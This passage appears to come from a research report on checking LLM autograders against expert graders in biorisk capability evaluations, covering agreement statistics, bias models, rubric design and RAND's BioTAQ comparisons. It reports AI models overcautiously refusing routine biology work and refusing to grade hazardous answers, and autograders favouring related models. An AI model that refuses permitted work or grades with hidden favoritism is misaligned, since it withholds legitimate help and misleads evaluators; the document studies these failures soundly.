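recall = faults correctly flagged/all answers with the fault

In the plasmid protocol from the first section, washing the column with water rinses the DNA away. Suppose experts find this mistake in four of ten answers, and the autograder withholds the points from two of those four and from no others. Its precision is 100 percent, its recall is 50 percent, and it agrees with the experts on 80 percent of the answers. Each mistake it misses gives an answer two undeserved points. Neither precision nor recall is useful alone. For example, an autograder that flagged every answer would have perfect recall.

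The developer also has to say which answers it is trying to detect. If the aim in the ten-answer example is to detect passing answers, the autograder has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 50 percent, since only three of its six passes are correct.

Total scores can hide errors on individual items. If an autograder wrongly awards two points for the wash and wrongly withholds two for the neutralization step, its total is still correct. Averages can hide errors in the same way. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark for understanding people's actions, averages three scores for each item before calculating the combined error, and notes that the result is not the average of the three separate errors. The combined error can be much smaller than that average when the separate errors offset each other.

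In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), people and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked 15,891 events that a language model had extracted from 52 discharge summaries. Their agreement was 0.972 by AC1 but 0.655 by kappa. On the rare errors alone, a measure that combines precision and recall was 0.669. The people and Gemini found similar numbers of errors overall, so a signed bias calculated from those counts would have been close to zero, even though Gemini missed 169 (96.6 percent) of the errors in which a label tied a patient's earlier or long-standing condition to the date of admission.

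Agreement varies between criteria even for the same grader. In the psychosis study, kappa between a model and the human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across models and criteria. A developer with enough answers should therefore report results for each rubric item, or at least for the items that determine whether a protocol works.

### Ranking models and applying thresholds

A hypothetical erratic autograder makes errors of the same sizes as the lenient one in the example, but some of its scores are too high and others too low. Its scores for the ten answers are 4, 1, 6, 3, 3, 8, 7, 5, 9 and 8.

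| Measure | Lenient autograder | Erratic autograder |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Rank correlation | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Signed bias | +1.6 | 0 |
| Normalized mean absolute error | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| ICC (absolute agreement) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Agreement on pass or fail | 70% | 70% |
| Pass rate (experts: 30%) | 60% | 40% |

Four of the measures are identical, although the autograders fail in different ways and suit different jobs.

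Rank correlation is the most useful measure for ranking models. It doesn't change if the autograder adds 1.6 points to every model's average, because the order stays the same. Ideally, it should compare the models' average scores, because random errors on single answers mostly cancel in an average. In the law study, the model's and experts' grades for individual solutions had a correlation of only 0.76. But when Nagl and colleagues ranked 12 AI systems with five other model graders, the rank correlations with the original ranking were between 0.92 and 0.97. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because model graders can share the same mistakes.

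Leniency harms a ranking when scores approach the top of the scale. The lenient autograder gives 9 to both an answer worth 7 and one worth 8. As models improve, more of their answers will score near 10, and the differences between the best models' scores will disappear. An autograder also distorts a ranking if it is more lenient towards some models than others.

A developer who compares average scores with a fixed threshold needs to know the signed bias, which is the autograder's average minus the experts' average. If the threshold is 6, the experts' average of 5.4 is below it and the lenient autograder's 7.0 is above it, however high the correlation between their scores. The bias here is 1.6 points. Even with only ten answers, its 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.2 to 2.0 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

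If the threshold is a pass rate, only errors that change a verdict matter. The lenient autograder wrongly passes three answers and wrongly fails none, which raises the pass rate by 30 percentage points. The erratic one wrongly passes two and wrongly fails one, which raises it by 10. A developer should count both wrong passes and wrong fails at the actual pass mark. A bias of 1.6 points matters much more if many answers are just below that mark than if almost all are far from it.

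Some studies report several measures together. For example, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports both correlations, mean absolute error and signed bias. Calculating them all requires no further grading once the scores exist. For biorisk evaluations, where crossing a threshold can trigger new safeguards, reporting a correlation without the signed bias is not enough.

### Could the autograder replace an expert?

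None of these statistics comes with a natural pass mark, but the alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, does. It checks in four steps whether the autograder agrees with the remaining experts as well as a left-out expert does:

1. Leave out one expert. For each answer, measure the distance from the autograder's score to the remaining experts' scores, and the distance from the left-out expert's score to the same scores. For numerical scores, the distance is the root mean squared difference.
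2. Calculate the share of answers on which the autograder is at least as close as the left-out expert (ρ_f), and the share on which the expert is at least as close as the autograder (ρ_h). A tie counts towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the autograder's lower cost.
4. Repeat for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate, ω, is the share of experts against whom the autograder succeeds. It passes if ω is at least 0.5.

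In the example, the autograder gave answer 5 a score of 7, and the experts' score was 5. Suppose the experts' score is the average of three scores, 4, 5 and 6. If we leave out the expert who gave 4, the remaining scores are 5 and 6. The 4 and the autograder's 7 are equally far from them, so the autograder ties with that expert. If we leave out either of the other experts, that expert's score is closer to the remaining two than the autograder's is. The autograder therefore has one tie and two losses on this answer.

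The statistical test in the third step is usually a *t*-test. For each answer, *d* is 1 if only the expert counts as at least as close, −1 if only the autograder does, and 0 for a tie. With *s* as the standard deviation of *d*:

*t* = (average *d* − ε)/(*s*/√*n*)

With fewer than 30 answers, Calderon and colleagues recommend a test that does not assume a normal distribution, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

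The allowance, ε, has a large effect. Suppose that on 100 answers the autograder is closer 35 times, the left-out expert is closer 45 times, and they tie 20 times. The autograder is somewhat worse, with ρ_f at 0.55 and ρ_h at 0.65. With ε at 0.2, *t* is about −1.1, which is not significant, so the autograder fails. With the same proportions over 400 answers, *t* would be about −2.2 and it would pass. So an autograder may fail the test only because the sample was too small, and it can pass while being worse than the expert.

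Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts are more expensive and usually more reliable. In their simulations, a model exactly as reliable as the human graders passed with fewer than 50 answers when ε was 0.2, but not when it was below 0.1. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if researchers can justify them, partly by the harm that mistakes could do. In a test for dangerous capabilities, that harm is a good reason to set ε low, or to zero.

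Skewed scores can also distort the result. On one set of article summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89 percent of the time. Mistral-v3 gave similarly high scores, and its average advantage probability (ρ_f averaged over the human graders) on this criterion was 0.87, against about 0.45 for the other models. But across all four criteria, the correlation between its scores and people's was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each criterion separately and propose giving more weight to rare scores.

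The law study applied the test to grading similar to that of long-form biorisk questions, with experts scoring long answers against rubrics. Two of six models passed on solutions that people had written or co-written, both with a winning rate of 0.60. But the study had only five reviewers, and none scored more than 21 solutions. The 95 percent interval for the main model's winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95, which is too wide to establish that the model could replace a reviewer.

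Nagl and colleagues also tried a version for cases with only one trusted expert. It compares the model with each of the other graders to see which comes closer to that expert's scores. GPT-5.4-mini again had a winning rate of 0.60 on human-written solutions, but its rate fell to zero on solutions written by language models. This matters for biorisk evaluations, where most answers come from models. Evaluators with only one virologist could use this version, but a model can pass it easily if the other graders are weak.

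The newer test by Omar and colleagues limits how far agreement may fall when the model takes one expert's place. The limit depends on how much the experts disagree, and by default it is a tenth of their disagreement. If agreement among three experts is 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4, so agreement may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. In simulations where the researchers knew whether the model or the people were more reliable, this test led to more correct decisions than the original.

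Both tests measure whether a model could replace one expert on a panel, but developers usually want it to replace the whole panel. The difference matters if the model is biased. Experts who are each two points off in different directions can still have an accurate average. An autograder that scores every answer 1.6 points too high may come closer to the panel than any single expert does and pass the test, but it would double the pass rate in the example if it graded alone.

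### Separating leniency from favoritism

Agreement statistics show that an autograder differs from the experts, but not whether it is lenient towards everyone, favors certain models or rewards long answers. In the UK AI Security Institute's framework, Dubois and colleagues estimate these effects all at once with a regression model.

A score from 0 to 10 is not quite a measurement, since the step from 5 to 6 may represent a bigger improvement than the step from 9 to 10. The framework therefore assumes that each answer has a position, φ, on a hidden continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the possible scores. The chance of a score of *j* or lower depends on the distance between φ and the cutpoint *c*ⱼ:

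log(*P*(score ≤ *j*)/*P*(score > *j*)) = *c*ⱼ − φ

The simplest version has only a grader effect:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader

The grader variable is +1 for the autograder and −1 for the human, so the difference between them is 2β₁. In the ten-answer example, the odds of passing rise from 3:7 to 6:4, a factor of 3.5. This is a difference of log(3.5), or about 1.25, on the hidden scale.

The next step adds the model that wrote the answer:

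φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The developer can now learn from one analysis how lenient the autograder is and which model is better, but this analysis assumes that the autograder is equally lenient towards both models. To test for favoritism, Dubois and colleagues add an interaction term, β₃(grader, model), with a separate value for every combination of grader and answering model.

Suppose experts give model A an average of 6 and model B an average of 5, while an autograder built on model A gives them 8 and 5.5. The gap grows from 1 point to 2.5, and the interaction term captures the extra 1.5 points. If the autograder were merely lenient, it would raise both averages by about the same amount, and the gap would stay near 1 point. Human scores are important here because if two autograders built on rival models disagree, their scores alone cannot show which one scores a related model too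 generously.

Similarly, the term β₄(grader) × length estimates how much each grader's scores rise as answers get longer. Long answers can deserve higher scores, since a complete protocol takes more space than a sketch, but a steeper rise for the autograder than for the experts is a sign of a problem. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate this approach on choices between two answers, using the difference in their lengths, and note that it also works for scores.

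The analysis is Bayesian. It starts with a broad range of plausible values for each effect and narrows that range using the data, so every estimate comes with a range of uncertainty. According to the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a plain-language account of the framework, this is useful because evaluation data are often noisy or limited. The developer then checks whether each added term improves the model's predictions and whether its effect is large enough to matter.

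Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional researcher and simulated scores. In their examples, the autograders give lower scores than the human graders, and one of the two answering models is clearly better. Each autograder seems to favor the model it is related to, but the uncertainty ranges partly overlap, so Dubois and colleagues call for more data before drawing a firm conclusion. In the pairwise example, the autograder prefers longer answers. Because the scores are simulated, these results show that the method can find such patterns but are not evidence about how real autograders behave.

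Another of their examples shows how to tell bias from noise. Krippendorff's alpha between the simulated graders is below zero, but it rises substantially after they remove each grader's average leniency, so much of the disagreement was bias. In the ten-answer example, subtracting 1.6 points from each of the lenient autograder's scores raises its quadratic weighted kappa from 0.74 to 0.97. The erratic autograder has no average bias to subtract, so its kappa stays at 0.74.

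The versions of the framework described here assume that all graders share the same cutpoints, so they would not fully capture an autograder that uses only the top half of the scale. The framework also needs answers from several models, scored by both experts and autograders. With 48 answers from four models, each combination of grader and model would have only 12, probably too few to detect anything but strong favoritism. If all 48 answers come from one model, as in the biology set that Dev and colleagues used, the framework cannot estimate the interaction between grader and model.

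## Choosing the model, the prompt and the form of the rubric

The developer of an autograder has to decide which model to use, what information to give it, how the rubric divides up the points, and how many times to run it. With a double-scored sample, the developer can try several designs and keep the one whose scores come closest to the experts'. RAND has published a detailed comparison of this kind that includes biology answers. In its tests, a single prompt containing the whole rubric usually did as well as more elaborate designs.

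### Which model grades

For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and three candidate models judged whether responses to 101 tasks met each item in a rubric. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. GPT-4.1's average kappa with the experts was 0.605, o4-mini's was 0.603, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 0.535. *PRBench* uses o4-mini because it agreed with the experts almost as well as GPT-4.1 and cost less to run. Unlike GPT-4.1, o4-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Reasoning made no visible difference here, but it may matter more when a grader has to work out whether a protocol would fail, which is harder than deciding whether a response mentions something.

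Models trained specifically to grade do not always grade better than general-purpose models. Dev and colleagues tested Prometheus, a family of open-weight models fine-tuned for evaluation. On student essays, its normalized mean absolute error was 0.286, while five general-purpose models had errors between 0.119 and 0.136 with the same rubric. Dev and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the older, weaker model that Prometheus was built on. Prometheus can also read only 4,096 tokens at a time, so a long-form answer of more than 3,000 tokens would leave little room for the question and rubric.

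### Why hazardous answers often need a helpful-only grader

The prompt for grading a long-form biorisk question may contain a detailed protocol for something dangerous. A released model has usually been trained to refuse such material, and it may refuse to grade it too. The biology software company LatchBio argues in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that refusals already disrupt legitimate research. It quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who uses frontier models for bioengineering and whose "daily experience is one of frustration". The accompanying paper, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), describes 107 tests by 14 experts, with 61 routine research tasks and 46 that a model should refuse. These tests evaluate AI agents rather than graders, but a model that refuses routine biology tasks is a poor candidate for grading answers about hazardous biology.

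A grader is most likely to refuse the most detailed and dangerous answers, which are the ones that should score highest, so its refusals distort the results more than random ones would. Suppose 20 of 100 answers should score 9 points and the other 80 should score 4, so the correct average is 5. An autograder refuses to grade ten of the best answers and grades the rest correctly. If the developer drops those ten, the average falls to 4.6. If the software records them as zeros, it falls to 4.1. Either way, the model under test looks less capable than it is, and the number of high-scoring answers halves.

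An autograder that marks an answer down for being dangerous gives no error message. A developer can check for this by comparing the autograder's signed bias on hazardous answers with its signed bias on harmless answers of similar length and difficulty.

One remedy for refusals is to explain the task in the prompt. The grading prompt in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a study of safety methods, tells DeepSeek-V3.2 that it is "only classifying existing text, not being asked to perform the harmful request". This may be enough when the grader only has to give a one-word verdict on whether a response is harmful. It is less likely to work when the grader has to discuss, item by item, whether a dangerous protocol is correct, and it can't help if the provider runs a separate filter that blocks the text.

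Using a helpful-only model deals with the cause. Developers have helpful-only versions of their own models, but an outside tester needs special access from a developer, or an open-weight model that rarely refuses. Removing refusals may also change a model's performance. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, o1 scored higher with its safety training than without it. So the developer should validate the exact version that will do the grading, rather than assume results for the released version carry over.

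The developer should count a grader's refusals separately from scores of zero, whichever model does the grading. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, checks the answers it tests for refusals in two stages. Software looks for typical refusal phrases, then a model checks whether the response still contains substantive content. The results matched human labels for 498 of 500 responses. A similar check could run on an autograder's own output.

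### What the grader sees

Most autograders in this field get the question, the answer and a rubric, and otherwise rely on the model's training. Pencharz and colleagues report that their autograder, set up this way, could not check facts and occasionally gave credit for information that was not in the answer.

A reference answer gives the grader something to compare with. In the plasmid example, the grader is more likely to catch the mistake when the reference protocol lists an ethanol buffer and the answer lists water. But the reference shows only one of several workable methods, and the grader may repeat any mistakes in the reference. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, had models mark physics work with no solution, a correct solution, a false solution, and examples to anchor the scale.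 A biosecurity developer could adapt the false-solution test by putting the water wash into the reference protocol and checking whether the grader starts to penalize ethanol.

The physics paper's title gives its main conclusion, that a model's marking is valid to the extent that explicit criteria can determine the marks. Such criteria can determine whether a protocol includes a neutralization step, but they can determine whether it is "clear enough for a beginner" only if the rubric spells out what a beginner needs.

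Another option is to let the grader search for evidence. SciHazard's scoring system retrieves evidence from the internet and a specialist knowledge base, then has a model write a ten-item checklist covering specifications, procedure and validation. The system compares the answer with the checklist in two passes. This saves experts from writing a rubric for every question, but it means a model both writes and applies the standard. A bad source can distort the checklist and the grading. A search about a dangerous procedure may also send sensitive terms to an outside company.

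Code can grade some parts of an answer without a language model. *ChemArgus* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, uses code to check chemical structures, equations and calculated values, so two correct ways of writing the same molecule get the same credit. A model grades only the explanations and experimental reasoning. For each point in the rubric, the model returns a verdict, supporting evidence and a confidence level, and the system stores the whole exchange. In a plasmid protocol, code could check the dilution arithmetic and the model could grade the wash step. The stored evidence would also speed up an expert's review, because the expert could go straight to the sentence that earned the points.

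### How the rubric divides up the points

The UK institute's rubric has levels from 0 to 10, and the grader stops at the first level the answer fails. Pencharz and colleagues found that this can give the same score to answers of very different quality. For example, two protocols may both score 2 because they lack the same essential component. With that component added, one would score 3 and the other 8. The autograder therefore gives a second score. The developers put all the requirements into one list, assign each of them one to four points according to its importance and difficulty, and report the percentage of points earned.

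The level reached estimates how likely the protocol is to work, and the percentage measures how much relevant knowledge it contains. The faulty plasmid protocol, which fails at the wash, reaches level 5 out of 10 but scores 80 percent. Both measures are reasonable, but a safety threshold should specify which it uses.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rubric that combines the two ideas. It has 14 pass-or-fail indicators for stages of a biology protocol, weighted by their importance to the protocol's success, with additional values for parts whose order matters. Two outside specialists helped write the rubric. The report used it on protocols from a study with only 20 participants and did not test any protocol in a laboratory, so nobody can tell whether the weights reflect what makes a protocol work.

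The rubrics in *LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, instead describe four kinds of answer, worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, and the grader picks the closest. The grader can also give half points under set conditions. It considers only the first substantive claim or complete procedure that answers the question. This rule is worth borrowing because without it, a model could list water, ethanol and salt buffer as possible washes and get credit for the right one.

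Items with only two possible scores seem easier to grade consistently. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which covers AI research reports, agreement between people and model graders was 0.72–0.76 on yes-or-no items and 0.53–0.57 on items with a middle option for partial credit. These figures are F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) averaged over the possible labels. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good answers from bad. But random guessing on evenly split labels would score about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three, so much of the 20-point difference may come from having an extra option.

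Yes-or-no items are still a good default for protocols, since narrower items can usually replace partial credit. For example, "Washes the column correctly" could be split into one item for using an ethanol buffer and another for removing the leftover ethanol, which would interfere with later steps.

The rubric's wording matters as much as the number of options. In one of the UK institute's tasks, a plan for genetically modifying petunias, the rubric required answers to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene. Many answers proposed a generic vector, which the autograder tended to accept but experts using the same rubric did not. Pencharz and colleagues suggest either dropping the requirement, if experts agree it is unnecessary, or stating in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong. In the study that used DeepSeek-V3.2, three rubrics for judging harmfulness gave the same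 label to 545 of 624 responses, so the choice of rubric mattered for about one response in eight.

### RAND's first autograder

Later work compared grading methods using biology answers from RAND's June 2025 study. In that study, Persaud and colleagues asked 11 models for laboratory protocols and also gave them knowledge questions. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best, and models with better general reasoning tended to score higher. We would expect this pattern if the autograder worked, but also if it gave higher scores to fluent writing, which stronger models also tend to produce.

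Persaud and colleagues reported that the autograder reached parity with experts, based on a comparison of its scores for model responses with experts' scores using the same rubrics. They called this check preliminary and wanted a more rigorous study. They also planned to cover more techniques and threat models, and to improve how the rubrics dealt with clarity and the order of steps.

A rubric that gives a point for each step present can miss steps that are in the wrong order. For example, a plasmid protocol that binds the DNA to the column before breaking open the cells contains all the required steps and could get full marks, even though it would yield no plasmid DNA.

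BioTAQ (Biology Techniques and Questions) is a dataset of the biologists' 48 questions about engineering bacteria, with answers by Mistral-7B. Each question has its own rubric of 1 to 22 items, each worth one point, with no partial points. The three biologists who scored the answers had no special training in the rubrics, and the average of their scores is the expert reference score.

### Five ways to grade the same answers

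Dev and colleagues, also at RAND, used BioTAQ and three other datasets to test five grading methods.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single rubric | One call contains the question, the answer, the whole rubric and the scale |
| List of items | A separate call for each rubric item returns 0 or 1, and software adds them up |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples |
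| Criteria decomposition | A model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm sets their weights |
| Prompt optimization | A program called DSPy searches for instructions that give the lowest error on practice answers |

The other datasets were TwistDNA, the 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA; PERSUADE, a sample of 235 school essays scored from 1 to 6; and HarmBench, 596 responses to many kinds of harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 for how far they complied. The list method suits rubrics with definite items, so Dev and colleagues used it on the two biology datasets. They used criteria decomposition on the essays and HarmBench, where grading is more subjective.

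The five graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On BioTAQ, their normalized mean absolute errors were:

| Grader | Single rubric | List of items | Metaprompting | Prompt optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
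| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| Three nonexperts | 0.187 | | | |

On a question worth ten points, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric was typically 1.2 points away from the experts' average, compared with 1.9 for the nonexperts and 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Grading item by item reduced Haiku's error to about 1.6 points and helped the two mini models a little, but it made the two larger models slightly worse. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models, unlike larger ones, struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt.

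This explanation is plausible, but only Haiku's improvement is large compared with the uncertainty. The 95 percent intervals for its error are 0.207–0.323 with the single rubric and 0.109–0.208 with item-by-item grading. For GPT-4.1 they are 0.086–0.163 and 0.096–0.201, so the single rubric's advantage could easily be chance. The pattern also doesn't hold on TwistDNA, where item-by-item grading was worse for all five models, including the small ones.

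*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares the same two approaches on far more data and finds little difference. Gemini was 1.4 percentage points more accurate over 4,972 judgments when it was given the whole rubric. Another model, Luna, was half a percentage point less accurate with the whole rubric over 3,434 judgments, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A capable model can usually grade the whole rubric in one call, which is also cheaper. With a 14-item rubric and a 3,000-token answer, grading item by item means processing 42,000 tokens of the answer instead of 3,000. Separate calls may still be worthwhile for very long rubrics. Dev and colleagues found that the list method's error fell as the number of items grew, but they had only one question at each length from 17 to 22 items. Part of that fall is probably arithmetic, because one wrong item changes the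 score by half the scale with two items but by less than a twentieth with 22.

### Why elaborate prompts did not help

Prompt optimization had a higher error than the single rubric in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes only slightly. Metaprompting did about as well as the single rubric on essays but much worse on HarmBench, where GPT-4.1's error, for example, rose from 0.098 to 0.436. Criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric for every model on both datasets where Dev and colleagues tried it.

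The most likely cause is the material used to optimize the prompts and the criteria weights. Expert-scored answers are scarce, so Dev and colleagues used synthetic ones. GPT-4.1 wrote each answer to earn a particular score, and o4-mini graded it. The researchers kept the answer if o4-mini's score matched the intended one and the text was not too similar to existing answers. An expert then reviewed the set and corrected any wrong scores.

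Keeping only the answers on which two models agree removes many hard cases and can preserve mistakes that both models make. If GPT-4.1 mistakenly included a water wash in a plasmid protocol that was meant to be perfect, and o4-mini gave it full marks, the protocol would enter the practice set as a perfect answer unless the expert noticed. The optimizer would then favor prompts that lead the grader to accept the water wash. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two models may hide subtle biases of this kind.

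For essays, performance on the synthetic practice answers poorly predicted performance on real ones. With criteria decomposition in the form used for the main test (two criteria with three subcriteria each), GPT-4.1 mini's error rose from 0.090 on synthetic essays to 0.142 on real ones, GPT-4o mini's from 0.109 to 0.167, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 0.110 to 0.180. A developer who looked only at the synthetic results would have expected this method to grade better than the simple prompt, but all three models graded real essays worse with it.

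Some results look more like a malfunction than ordinary overfitting. On TwistDNA, four models had the same error after prompt optimization, 0.188, and identical figures in the statistical comparison with the baseline. Four models are unlikely to have the same error by chance on 70 logs. The optimized prompt may have led them all to give nearly every log the same score, or the software may have misread their output. Metaprompting on HarmBench gave four models errors of 0.436 or 0.437, which suggests a similar problem. These results are good evidence that automatic prompt changes can fail badly, but weaker evidence that neither method could work if carefully checked.

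Rewriting a rubric can also change what it rewards. The original PERSUADE rubric asks for appropriate examples, reasons and other evidence. The version that o4-mini rewrote asks for "text-based examples" and skillful use of quotations or paraphrases, although the assignments did not require students to use any source text. One of its rules gives the lowest score to an essay with any dimension at the lowest level, but another caps an essay at 3 if it is perfect on four dimensions and breaks down on the fifth, so the grader has to decide which applies. GPT-4.1's average error on the essays barely changed (0.131 instead of 0.134), so these flaws did little harm there. In a biology rubric, an invented requirement could lead the grader to take points off a protocol that works.

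For these reasons, an expert should read any rubric that a model has rewritten, and the developer should test it on real answers scored by experts. RAND's recommendation to start with the single rubric is sensible because that method is the cheapest to run and leaves the experts' wording intact.

### How GPT-4.1 compared with nonexperts

In the BioTAQ table, GPT-4.1's error is 6.7 percentage points lower than the nonexperts'. Yet Dev and colleagues' main statistical test puts the gap at only 1.5 points, which is not significant. The test is a regression that predicts the error from whether the grader is a person or the autograder. Its results depend on whether it also includes a separate effect for each individual grader:

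| Regression | Nonexpert baseline | Autograder's difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without grader effects | 0.187 | −0.053 | Yes |
| With grader effects | 0.137 | −0.015 | No |

The nonexperts' average error is 0.187, but Dev and colleagues give it as 0.137 in the version of their regression with grader effects, which they call their most conservative result. The likely explanation is that this regression can't separate the effects of individual graders from the effect of using the autograder. Each grader is always a person or always the autograder, so once the regression accounts for who graded an answer, the label "autograder" adds no information. Statistical software usually handles this by making one grader the baseline. If that happened here, 0.137 is one nonexpert's error, and the other two must have averaged about 0.212 for the overall average to be 0.187.

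On that reading, GPT-4.1 was about as accurate as one of the nonexperts and much more accurate than the other two. The 1.5-point gap then compares the autograder with a different person or group than the 6.7-point gap does, so it is not a more careful estimate of the same difference. The larger gap is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to replace a typical nonexpert, but three people are too few to show what is typical.

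The test also had little statistical power. Dev and colleagues calculated that it could reliably detect only a gap of 8 points or more, which is larger than any of the estimates. Its 288 scores came from only 48 answers, each graded three times by the autograder and once by each nonexpert. Scores for the same answer are related, so the regression probably understates the uncertainty.

It is also unclear what the nonexpert graders were told about using outside resources. The main text of the report says the instructions discouraged resources such as web searches, but an appendix says the graders were neither encouraged to use the internet or AI tools nor discouraged from using them. If any of them consulted a chatbot, the AI grader was partly being compared with another AI grader.

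Even if GPT-4.1 clearly outperformed nonexperts, this would not show that it can replace a biologist. That would require one of the tests described in the previous section. The result also would not show how well GPT-4.1 grades answers from models stronger than Mistral-7B.

RAND's choice of graders also limits the results. Four of the five came from OpenAI, all are now old, and none was a reasoning model, though Dev and colleagues recommend testing those. A reasoning model might find faults that GPT-4.1 misses, or make better use of an item-by-item rubric. These gains may not be detectable with BioTAQ, because Dev and colleagues think their datasets could be near the point where wrong expert scores and ambiguous questions account for much of the remaining error.

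### Repeated runs and panels

Running the same autograder several times removes some of the random variation in its scores. RAND's results suggest that this can matter even at a temperature of zero. GPT-4.1's error on BioTAQ was 0.120 in the main results, which used one run, but 0.134 in the regression without grader effects, which used three. This difference may be due to variation between runs, and it is larger than the gap between GPT-4.1's results with a single rubric and with metaprompting. A developer comparing prompts with errors this close should run each several times.

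A majority vote over several runs helps only with mistakes that the autograder makes less than half the time. Suppose it overlooks the water wash in 30 percent of runs. If the developer runs it nine times and takes the majority verdict, the chance of overlooking the fault falls to about 10 percent. But if it overlooks the fault in 70 percent of runs, the majority verdict is wrong about 90 percent of the time. Disagreement between the runs is still useful, because it identifies answers that an expert should read.

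A panel of different models can correct some mistakes that a single model would repeat. Pencharz and colleagues suggest drawing the graders from different model families to avoid bias, and reporting the median score. LabOPBench has GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade each answer separately, then combines their results. When two graders disagree there is no majority, so a third grader or a person needs to settle large differences.

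How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If *k* graders have errors of the same typical size σ, and the correlation between any two graders' errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is:

σ × √((1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*)

Averaging the scores of three graders reduces the typical error by 42 percent if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is only 14 percent, and even an unlimited number of graders could reduce the error by no more than 23 percent. Models that learned from similar texts may well share misconceptions about laboratory work, so developers should measure the correlation on the double-scored sample before paying for a panel. Adding a weak grader can also make the average less accurate. On BioTAQ, GPT-4.1 alone may be more accurate than the average of its scores and those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose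 error was twice as large.

A panel can also include people. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) examined the grading of student work in economics and medical education. On 91 of 103 criteria, replacing one human grader with a model did not reduce the group's agreement. This result is somewhat optimistic because it is for the best replacement model, and the study still concludes that people must review the scores.

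Refusals also make it harder to assemble a panel for biosecurity. A developer that has helpful-only versions of just its own models can't easily find graders from different families without using open-weight models.

The rule for combining the scores needs as much thought as the choice of graders. If two graders give the faulty plasmid protocol 10 and the third gives it 5 because of the water wash, the median is 10, and the fatal mistake has no effect on the result. Taking the lowest score would preserve the third grader's finding, but would also let one overly strict grader fail good protocols. A safer rule is to have each grader report any fault it rates as fatal, and to send the answer to an expert if any grader reports one.

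## Agreement with experts in other biology, medical and research grading

Few published studies compare an autograder with biologists on questions related to biosecurity. Persaud and colleagues found early signs of parity but called for a more rigorous study, and the later comparison by RAND used only 48 biology answers, all from one weak model. Researchers have also tested model graders in ordinary biology, medicine and AI research, where models come closest to experts when they check whether an answer meets one narrow requirement, and do worst when they judge whether a whole plan is good. But the studies also differ in many other ways, so the kind of judgment may not explain this pattern.

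### Biology

Long-Form Virology, a design exercise in six parts, closely resembles a long-form biorisk question. Zhang and colleagues included it in their study of novices and allowed up to 13 hours for it. They scored the answers with a rubric but do not state whether people or a model applied it, and they report no check of the grading.

Novices who could use language models averaged 0.534 on a scale from 0 to 1, and novices with only the internet averaged 0.582. The difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models added little because every participant received the key research paper. Grader bias could also have contributed, because across the whole study, people with access to models wrote longer responses with more step-by-step lists. A grader that marked this style down slightly could have produced a gap of this size, and one that marked it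 up could have hidden a larger gap.

The comparison between people and models on this exercise has a known flaw. The instructions for people left out a requirement in part six that accounted for three of that part's ten rubric items, so Zhang and colleagues scored people on the other seven and models on all ten. If all items count equally, an answer that meets five of the seven shared items and one of the other three scores 0.60 on the models' rubric and 0.71 on the people's. Averaged over six equally weighted parts, the difference is only about 0.02. Refusals probably had a larger effect, since two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and got zero for each refusal.

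The study's main finding is that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent across eight sets of tasks. Doubts about grading affect this finding much less, because at least 168 of the 210 tasks had fixed answer options, which software can mark.

BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA both test whether a model can find a mistake in a laboratory protocol. A model grades the BioLP-bench answers, according to LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench*, a page that tracks scores on the test. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of ProtocolQA with 125 questions. For each question, an expert takes a real protocol, introduces an error that would clearly spoil the result, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and describes the spoiled result. The model has to name the error. The prompt asks for only one error because models otherwise tend to suggest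 several changes.

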